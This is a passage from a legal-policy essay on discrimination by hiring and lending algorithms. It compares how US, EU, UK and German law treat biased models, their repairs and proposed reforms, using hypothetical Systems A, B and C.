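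Xiang discusses two other explanations of *Ricci*. One is that the city's decision created identifiable victims and so made race highly visible. If visibility is the problem, developers have a reason to hide how they use race. The other is that the Court distrusted a public employer open to political pressure, in which case it might worry less about a private company. Xiang concludes that the Court's reasoning leaves developers who act in advance in a very uncertain position.

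### Affirmative action after *SFFA*

Two scholarly defences of race-aware models disagree about when such a model needs to be justified as affirmative action. Jason Bent, in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?*, argues that using racial data with any fairness constraint shows an intention to treat races differently, even if the data is used only in training. He nevertheless thinks the law leaves room for it as affirmative action. Kim argues in *Race-Aware Algorithms* that one should first ask whether a given design discriminates against anyone, because it needs that kind of justification only if it does. A designer makes many choices in building a model and can consider race in some of them without treating white applicants worse.

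Kim's approach works well for the repaired System A, since men have no right to keep the higher cutoff that women used to face. It also works for a choice between two equally accurate models that each apply one standard to everyone. It helps less with System C, where the repaired model applies a stricter standard to men. Bent proposes that a change in any applicant's result should count as evidence of different treatment. Lohaus and colleagues object that retraining changes some results at random, so a claimant needs evidence of a systematic change.

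Bent wrote when affirmative action had stronger legal support. In *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), the Supreme Court had allowed a California county to promote a woman with an interview score of 73 over a man with 75, counting her sex as one factor. Later cases on university admissions made a distinction that is hard to apply to software. In 2003, the Court struck down a University of Michigan scheme that gave minority applicants 20 of the 100 points they needed for admission, but upheld the law school's unquantified use of race. Xiang points out that an algorithm cannot use race as one factor among many without giving it a number.

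In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023) (*SFFA*), the Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. It held that race may not count against an applicant, and that in a competition for limited places an advantage for some is a disadvantage for others. The same could be said of a repair that gives 75 of System C's jobs to women instead of men. *SFFA* concerned universities, the Constitution and the statute on federally funded programmes, so it did not overrule *Johnson*, but it makes *Johnson* a much weaker authority for an employer to rely on.

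The Court also warned universities not to do indirectly what they may not do directly, and that warning could apply to proxies chosen to favour a group. But it has not treated every design with a racial aim as unlawful. In 2024, it declined to hear a challenge to a selective Virginia high school that had dropped its entrance exam and reserved places for the best pupils of each middle school, partly to increase diversity. A lower court had upheld the policy, whose criteria did not include race. Declining a case sets no precedent, but it left that ruling in place, which gives some support for choosing neutral criteria with their effect on groups in mind.

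### Positive action in the EU and the UK

In European law, "positive action" means measures that favour a disadvantaged group. The EU treaties and the employment directive on sex discrimination allow member states to adopt such measures, but the Court of Justice has set limits that matter for automated decisions. In *Kalanke* (1995), it rejected a rule that automatically preferred a woman over an equally qualified man wherever women were under-represented. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar preference because the employer still had to consider reasons specific to the individual man. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a Swedish rule that preferred a sufficiently qualified candidate of the under-represented sex over a better qualified one.

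In the UK, section 159 of the Equality Act lets an employer prefer a candidate from a disadvantaged or under-represented group when two candidates are equally qualified. The preference must be proportionate, and the employer must not have a policy of favouring that group. Cheshire Police relied on this provision when it treated 127 candidates who had passed its selection process as equally qualified, then gave preference to some of them. In 2019, an employment tribunal upheld a direct discrimination claim by Matthew Furlong, a white heterosexual man, because the candidates were not in fact equally qualified.

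Neither legal system would allow the employer using System C to prefer a woman who scores 55 to a man who scores 65, if the score is a fair measure of their qualifications. Even a tie-break could be unlawful if the software always applies it in favour of women, because that looks like the automatic preference in *Kalanke* and the policy that section 159 excludes. It is safer for a manager to consider two equally qualified candidates individually. The employer can also act earlier, since UK law allows proportionate measures such as extra training for a disadvantaged group. If women score lower because they have had less training, extra training addresses the cause of the gap without setting different cutoffs for men and women.

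### Collecting the data

All of these repairs require data about groups, which European law restricts. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives extra protection to "special categories" of data, which include racial or ethnic origin, religious beliefs, health and sexual orientation, according to the annotated text of the EU AI Act's *Article 4a*. Sex and age are not on the list, so the employer in the hiring example needs only an ordinary legal basis to record applicants' sex. An employer that wants to check for racial bias must meet a much stricter test.

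The AI Act originally made an exception only for providers of high-risk systems, meaning the companies that develop them or put them on the market. Recruitment software generally counts as high-risk. Van Bekkum (2024), in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*, examines that exception, which was in Article 10(5) and accompanied a duty to look for biases in datasets and correct them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced the exception with Article 4a, in force since 27 July 2026. Article 4a also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, and providers and users of other AI systems. An employer that buys a hiring model can now rely on Article 4a to run its own tests on the model.

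The processing must be strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and several conditions apply:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- The organisation limits reuse, protects the data with measures such as pseudonymisation, and controls and documents access.
- It does not pass the data to other parties or let them see it.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
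- It records why it needed the data.

The extension was controversial. According to the National Law Review, the EU's data protection bodies recommended in January 2026 that the exception stay strictly necessary, clearly limited and subject to strong safeguards.

Article 4a permits organisations to process data, but it does not change the definition of direct discrimination. Its conditions are also easier to meet for some repairs than for others. An employer can use applicants' ethnicity to test or retrain a model and then delete it. Separate cutoffs for ethnic groups would require the ethnicity of every new applicant for as long as the system runs, which is hard to reconcile with the duty to delete. An employer that has deleted the data may also be unable to show a court how it tested the model, and the ban on access by others could make it difficult to use an outside auditor.

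The UK's Data Protection Act 2018 makes a similar distinction. One of its provisions allows organisations to use certain sensitive data, such as ethnicity and health, to monitor equality of opportunity, but not to make decisions about a particular person.

### What each kind of repair changes

A repair can change the training data, the target the model predicts, the features it receives, the training objective or the cutoffs, but knowing which of these it changes is not always enough to tell whether it is direct discrimination. Relabelling, for example, marks the most promising rejected women as hired and the least promising hired men as rejected until the hiring rates are equal. In System A's data, it changes the labels of 50 women who scored between 65 and 70 and 50 men who scored between 60 and 65. The new labels follow a single cutoff of 65, so the feature does not help a model predict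 them. In System C's data, the same procedure produces labels with a cutoff of 54 for women and 67.5 for men. If the model has an input that reveals sex, it will learn to apply different cutoffs to women and men, which nobody did before.

| What the repair changes | Example | Risk of a direct claim |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Correct labels so that they follow one standard | Low; higher if relabelling creates two standards |
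| Target | Predict measured performance instead of managers' appraisals | Low |
| Features | Remove the feature that Systems A and B penalise | Low; higher if the employer adds a proxy to favour a group |
| Training objective | Penalise a gap between men's and women's scores | Uncertain; depends on whether the model learns separate cutoffs |
| Cutoffs | Require 54 from women and 67.5 from men | High; banned for employment tests in the US, and outside the usual limits of positive action in the EU and UK |

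Two repairs can select the same people and still carry different legal risks. Suppose System C's score understates every woman's ability by a fifth because managers underrate women. A woman who scores 48 is then as able as a man who scores 60. The employer could multiply women's scores by 1.25, or it could find a fairer measure of performance and train a new model on it. If the new measure is accurate, the employer hires the same 400 men and 400 women either way. In the United States, the first method adjusts scores on the basis of sex, which the 1991 ban expressly forbids. The second applies one standard to everyone. In the EU and the UK, an employer that uses the first method could argue that a man and a woman with the same uncorrected score are not in comparable situations. It would need good evidence that the score understates ability by a fifth for the particular woman it hired as well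 as for women on average.

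## What the law should change

In the EU and the UK, classifying decisions by a model that never uses the protected characteristic as indirect discrimination lets the model's user try to justify them. In the United States, the same classification may now mean that no federal agency will pursue the complaint. Since April 2025 the federal government has been withdrawing from enforcement against disparate impact, the US equivalent of indirect discrimination. That leaves disparate treatment, which rarely covers a model that learned its rule without anyone intending it. American reformers therefore worry about losing the indirect claim, while European reformers worry more about whether claimants can prove their case.

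### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Executive Order 14281, of 23 April 2025, directed agencies to remove disparate impact from their guidance, rules and enforcement. The federal housing department explains the constitutional objection in a notice published in August (HUD 2026). An organisation must analyse its results by race to tell whether it risks liability, and it then has a reason to change those results by race, which the Constitution generally forbids. This objection fits System C fairly well if the hiring example concerns race instead of sex. It does not fit Systems A and B, because the employer can repair them with a single cutoff for everyone.

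The retreat has gone furthest for organisations that receive federal money. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act bars them from discriminating by race, colour or national origin, but since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) private claimants have been able to sue only for intentional discrimination. Agencies' own regulations still prohibited disparate impact. The Justice Department deleted that prohibition on 10 December 2025. The Transportation Department followed in June 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *USDOT Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026), and the Education Department in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). HUD proposed the same in its August notice. Where an agency has deleted the rule, nobody can bring a Title VI claim based on results alone.

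Housing law has changed less. In January 2026 HUD proposed to drop its disparate-impact regulations under the Fair Housing Act and leave the question to the courts. In August it still described this as a proposal. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Act itself allows disparate-impact claims, so a final rule would not end them.

In credit, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has rewritten the regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. According to CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the new rule, which took effect on 21 July 2026, removes the "effects test" and states that the Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, by NCLC, a consumer law centre that opposes the change, quotes the new official commentary. A neutral criterion now counts as discrimination only if it functions as a proxy "designed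 or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people by a protected characteristic. That wording does not cover a lender whose model learns a proxy without anyone's knowledge. The National Fair Housing Alliance has asked a federal court in Washington to set the rule aside.

Employment is different because Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) nevertheless advised the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) that its disparate impact guidelines were unconstitutional. The Office describes disparate impact as a way to "smoke out" intentional discrimination, in a passage reproduced in Religion Clause's *DOJ Opinion Says EEOC's Title VII Rules on Disparate Impact Are Unconstitutional* (2026), and says unequal results create liability only if they strongly suggest intent. The Justice Department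 adds that an employer need only show that a practice is reasonable, is useful or helps to serve a valid business purpose. A claimant must show that the specific practice caused the disparity and identify an equally effective alternative that would produce a smaller disparity.

That is hard to reconcile with the statute, which requires the employer to demonstrate that a practice is job related and consistent with business necessity. Congress adopted that wording in 1991 to reverse *Wards Cove v. Atonio* (1989), in which the Supreme Court had lightened the employer's burden in much the same way. According to a summary by the law firm Husch Blackwell, former EEOC leaders also object that the opinion treats selection procedures as "presumptively job-related" and relies on a concurrence in *Ricci* that no other justice joined.

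The opinion also works badly for blind models. If the doctrine is meant only to uncover hidden intent, there is none to uncover in System B when the employer did not know what the model had learned. The results would suggest that a recruiter was holding women to a higher standard, but the employer could truthfully answer that no recruiter had done so.

### What a claimant has left

The opinion does not amend Title VII or end private and state-law claims, as the National Law Review points out. A rejected applicant can still sue for disparate impact, as Derek Mobley is doing. But the EEOC has been closing charges that rest on disparate impact, and WIND-AM's *Civil rights agency drops a key tool used to investigate workplace discrimination* reports that workers therefore lose a publicly funded investigation by an agency that can compel an employer to provide information early on. For someone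 who has only a rejection email and no access to the model, losing that investigation may matter more than the change in doctrine.

The EEOC also plans to rescind its part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which contain the four-fifths rule. Its agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, according to the National Law Review.

If disparate treatment were the only claim left, women rejected by Systems A and B would usually lose unless they could prove intent. A woman rejected by System C would have no claim, even if managers' low opinion of women explained the entire gap.

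Whether a borrower can bring a disparate-impact claim already depends on the kind of loan and the state. If a lender uses the same model for mortgages and car loans, a rejected mortgage applicant can bring the claim under the Fair Housing Act. A rejected car buyer has to persuade a court that the CFPB has misread the credit statute, or rely on state law. NCLC considers the laws of California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York strong. Maryland amended its fair housing law in May 2026 to cover discriminatory effects. NFHA (2026), the housing alliance that is suing the CFPB, reports that fourteen state attorneys general said on 17 September that they would keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections.

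### Treating learned proxies as direct discrimination

Legislators could settle the argument about System B by amending the definition of direct discrimination. The amendment might say that a model rejects someone because of sex if it penalises an input only because earlier decision-makers treated the sexes differently. Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth argue that existing law already covers some learned proxies, but with an amendment claimants would not have to argue about the ten men who share the feature. The women who scored between 60 and 70 would win against both System A and System B, and the employer could not justify the double standard.

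Whether a court classes discrimination as direct or indirect also affects what a claimant can recover. A Title VII claimant who proves only disparate impact cannot get compensatory or punitive damages. In the UK, a tribunal that finds unintentional indirect discrimination must consider other remedies before it awards compensation.

The amendment's drawback is that employers would be strictly liable for a pattern they may not have known about. It would also cover the weaker version of System B, where many of those who lose jobs are men. So much workplace data reflects prejudice that a cautious employer might drop career breaks or part-time work from its model even where they are relevant to the job. Legislators could limit the rule to models trained on human decisions about the same question, such as whom to interview. They could also borrow from section 109 of the UK's Equality Act, under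 which an employer is not liable for an employee's discrimination if it took all reasonable steps to prevent it. That would reward employers for testing, but it would allow a defence that is not normally available for direct discrimination.

None of this would help the women whom System C rejects, since that model has only one standard.

### A stricter test of justification

Alternatively, the law could leave all three systems under indirect discrimination and make the defence harder to establish. A statute could provide that agreement with past decisions or managers' appraisals is not enough to show that a model works, and that the employer must have compared alternatives before using it. Employers using Systems A and B would then struggle to justify using the feature instead of a single cutoff of 65. The employer using System C would have to show that its score measures ability and not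 just managers' opinions of women.

Fu and colleagues (2022) and Shimao and colleagues (2025), both cited by Huang and Hooker, found that firms invest less in accuracy when they expect to have to equalise outcomes, and that they do so where better models would matter most. These findings suggest a danger in requiring equal outcomes. An employer that only has to justify a disparity still has a reason to invest in accuracy, because a model that accurately predicts a sound measure of performance is easier to defend.

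The heavier burden would fall on small employers that buy a model and have nothing to compare it with. Some would go back to reading CVs themselves, which is not obviously better for women. One could also object in principle that if System B is only indirectly discriminatory, its user may in theory justify holding women to a higher standard, even if courts would rarely accept the justification.

### Banning proxies by statute

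A ban on proxies has to say what a proxy is. Prince and Schwarcz's test, whether an input predicts the outcome only because of its link to the protected group, can be put in numbers. Suppose that having a feature lowers a person's chance of a good outcome by *β*, and being a woman lowers it by *γ*. A simple model that receives the feature but not sex will learn to penalise the feature by

*β* + *γδ*

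where *δ* is women's share of the people with the feature minus their share of the people without it. In System B, *δ* is 0.9 − 0.1, or 0.8. Among applicants who scored between 60 and 70, the old recruiters rejected every woman and hired every man, so *γ* is 1 and *β* is 0. The penalty is 0.8, and all of it comes from the link to sex.

Real inputs are seldom so clear. If the feature itself lowered the chance of success by 0.2 and being a woman lowered it by 0.5, the model would learn a penalty of 0.6, of which 0.4 would come from the link to sex. A ban on inputs that are useful *only* because of that link would allow this feature, while a ban on inputs that are useful even *partly* because of it would forbid this feature and almost any other that correlates with both sex and success. Legislators could instead make the employer remove the 0.4 but let it keep the 0.2, as in Pope and Sydnor's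 method. The employer would then need to know applicants' sex to train the model.

Nor is it enough to list forbidden inputs, because a model trained for accuracy will find substitutes for the ones the legislature bans.

Enacted rules mostly avoid defining what counts as a proxy. Since 1 January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using postcodes as a proxy for protected groups when they use AI in recruitment and other employment decisions. The statute gives no test for whether a postcode is serving as a proxy or only as a measure of commuting distance. The same provision also forbids using AI that has the effect of discriminating. This clause may well cover more cases, because it does not depend on any particular input.

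Colorado's 2021 insurance law comes closer to a definition. An insurer discriminates unfairly if it uses outside data or a model that correlates with a protected characteristic and this leads to a disproportionately negative outcome. The outcome must also go beyond its reasonable correlation with the insurance practice, such as expected losses. In the example above, this definition would probably allow the 0.2 but leave the 0.4 open to challenge. In 2024, New York's insurance regulator issued guidance telling insurers to check whether outside data stands in for a protected group, look for disproportionate effects and search for less discriminatory alternatives. The guidance is not a statute, but an insurer that needs the regulator's approval has good reason to follow it.

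A ban based on Prince and Schwarcz's definition would cover Systems A and B, including the weaker version of B. It would not cover System C, because the score still predicts the recorded outcome among women and among men separately. A ban limited to postcodes would cover none of the three.

### Duties to test and disclose

Each of these options depends on someone finding out what the model does. The EU's AI Act requires the developer of a high-risk system to examine its training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. An employer that uses the system must tell applicants about it and assign someone to oversee it. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions. Unlike the data protection right, this right also covers decisions that are not solely automated. The 2026 regulation that widened access to sensitive data also postponed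 the main duties for recruitment systems until December 2027.

Colorado's general AI law of 2024, in its original form, went further. It required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Users also had to carry out annual impact assessments, give reasons for adverse decisions and offer an appeal to a human where feasible. Only the attorney general could enforce these duties, so a rejected applicant could not have sued under the act. In 2025 the legislature postponed the act's start from February to June 2026 while industry pressed for a narrower law. A presidential order of December 2025 singled out the act on the ground that it might force models to produce false results. That objection assumes the training labels are true. If the employer using System A adopts a single cutoff, its model will agree less often with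 the old recruiters, but that does not make its results about the applicants false.

New York City's rules on hiring software show that a weak duty can achieve little. Since 2023 employers there have had to publish an annual audit of impact ratios before using certain automated tools. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) examined 391 employers and found audits from only 18. Some of the others may have had no duty to publish, since each employer decides for itself whether its software is covered. Impact ratios can also mislead, because an audit of them would rank System B as the fairest of the three hiring systems, despite its double standard. A useful duty would also require employers to compare people with similar scores and to say where the scores came from.

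The law also has to define what counts as passing an audit. Huang and Hooker propose that a firm should have to show that any gap between groups lies within a stated tolerance. Suppose the tolerance is five percentage points, and an audit of 2,000 applicants finds a gap of three points with a standard error of two. This gap is not statistically significant, so the employer will say that its model passed. But the true gap could easily be six points. Under Huang and Hooker's rule, the result is "insufficient information", and the employer has to collect more data.

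Disclosure alone does not correct a model. Huang and Hooker cite an experiment by Rhue (2024) in which an algorithm's biased scores influenced people labelling emotions even after they were told about its limitations. A manager who knows that a hiring score underrates women may still be swayed by it. Testing also creates evidence that claimants can use, so a voluntary scheme puts the employers that test most thoroughly at greater legal risk. Requiring all employers to test removes that disadvantage, although they may still run only the tests that the law specifies.

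### Unfair-practices law

Consumer protection law might reach some of these models without anyone having to classify the discrimination as direct or indirect. Under US federal law, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. *Algorithmic UDAP* (Gillis, Stacy and colleagues, 2025) compares this test with disparate impact in lending and argues that the two differ more than regulators have assumed. The unfairness test weighs harm against benefit, whereas disparate impact depends on whether the lender could have met its needs with a less discriminatory model.

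Suppose a lender used System A, B or C to choose borrowers. A woman could not reasonably avoid a penalty on a feature she did not know about, and losing a loan might well be a substantial injury. The penalty in Systems A and B brings no benefit that a single cutoff would not also bring. With System C, the lender could point to lower losses and cheaper credit for everyone else, and might win on that ground even if a fairer model existed. The test may not apply to the original hiring example, because a job applicant is not obviously the employer's consumer.

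The FTC, the federal consumer protection agency, abandoned this approach in August 2026, when it announced that it would no longer pursue disparate-impact claims in any context and that its unfairness statute "contains no antidiscrimination cause of action". Consumer Finance Monitor notes that this reverses the position the agency took against the car dealer Passport Automotive Group. The CFPB had tried a similar approach in its examination manual, but a court struck that down in 2023 and the bureau dropped its appeal in 2025. One of the FTC's commissioners had objected in *Passport* that Congress never wrote disparate impact into the statute. That objection is fair, because a legislature can pass a discrimination law if it wants one.

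Gillis and colleagues report that every state has a statute on unfair or deceptive practices, but that seven states exclude most lenders and twenty-one exempt insurers, the businesses that rely most on predictive models. The statutes' ban on deception may be more useful than their ban on unfairness. If a vendor promises employers that its model is unbiased because it never receives an applicant's sex, System A disproves that claim.

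### Germany and the UK

German legislators are considering a reform of the General Equal Treatment Act, which implements the EU directives. Lorch and Streitbörger (2026), in *Ein neues Gesetz für gestern* ("A new law for yesterday"), criticise the draft for leaving out algorithmic discrimination. In one of their examples, a delivery company's face-recognition check failed to recognise a Black driver and so locked him out of his work account.

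The Act does not mention automated decisions, but it still covers them, because its definitions do not depend on whether a person or a program decides. The driver could argue that a check applied to everyone puts Black workers at a particular disadvantage, but he would have difficulty getting the error rates. In a 2023 opinion for Germany's Federal Anti-Discrimination Agency, the lawyers Indra Spiecker and Emanuel Towfigh recommended that the Act expressly mention automated decisions, require disclosure and make discrimination easier to prove. Disclosure and easier proof would help the driver far more than an express mention of automated decisions.

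In the UK, Lord Holmes of Richmond has introduced a private member's bill that would create an AI authority. One of the principles guiding the authority would be that AI should not, so far as reasonably practicable, perpetuate unlawful discrimination found in its input data. This principle covers Systems A and B, but a rejected applicant could not sue under it because it is addressed to the regulator. A model bill that the Trades Union Congress published in 2024 would help claimants more directly, by shifting the burden of proof to employers that use AI for important decisions about workers. It would also protect employers that had properly audited a system they bought.

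### Choosing between the options

| Option | Systems A and B | System C | Gap it closes | What it may over-deter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned proxies as direct discrimination | Unlawful, usually without a defence | No change | Employers' ignorance of what a model has learned | Job-related inputs that correlate with sex |
| Stricter justification | Very hard to justify | Lawful only if the score is sound and no fairer model would do | The defence that a model matches biased labels | Small employers' use of bought models |
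| Statutory ban on proxies | Unlawful if the definition covers learned proxies | No change | The dispute over 90 and 100 per cent | Inputs that are partly proxies and partly relevant |
| Testing and disclosure | Reveals the double standard if the test compares similar scores | Reveals the gap, but not always its cause | Claimants' lack of evidence | Use of AI by firms that cannot afford the tests |
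| Unfair-practices law | Could cover lenders, but probably not employers | Depends on the balance of harm and benefit | Decisions that discrimination law does not cover | Lending practices whose benefits are hard to prove |

The law should first require testing and disclosure, because a woman can do little with a right against System B if she cannot discover the feature. The test results should go to rejected applicants who bring a claim, as well as to a regulator. This matters most in the United States, where private claimants have lost the EEOC's help and states are the most likely to legislate.

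The best reform to combine with this option is a stricter test of justification, because none of the others deals properly with System C in hiring. It also removes the need to define a proxy. The law could then limit direct liability to cases where the employer trained its model on people's decisions about the same question and a test shows that the model applies their double standard. Such an employer has no good reason to keep the penalty that the double standard imposes, so it would lose very little by losing the justification defence.

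Any American version of these reforms will face the constitutional objection. A state can answer much of it by requiring employers to test for double standards and remove them, without requiring equal results. That answer does not help with System C, which already applies one standard to everyone. There, only a better measure of ability, if one exists, would narrow the gap without treating men and women differently.
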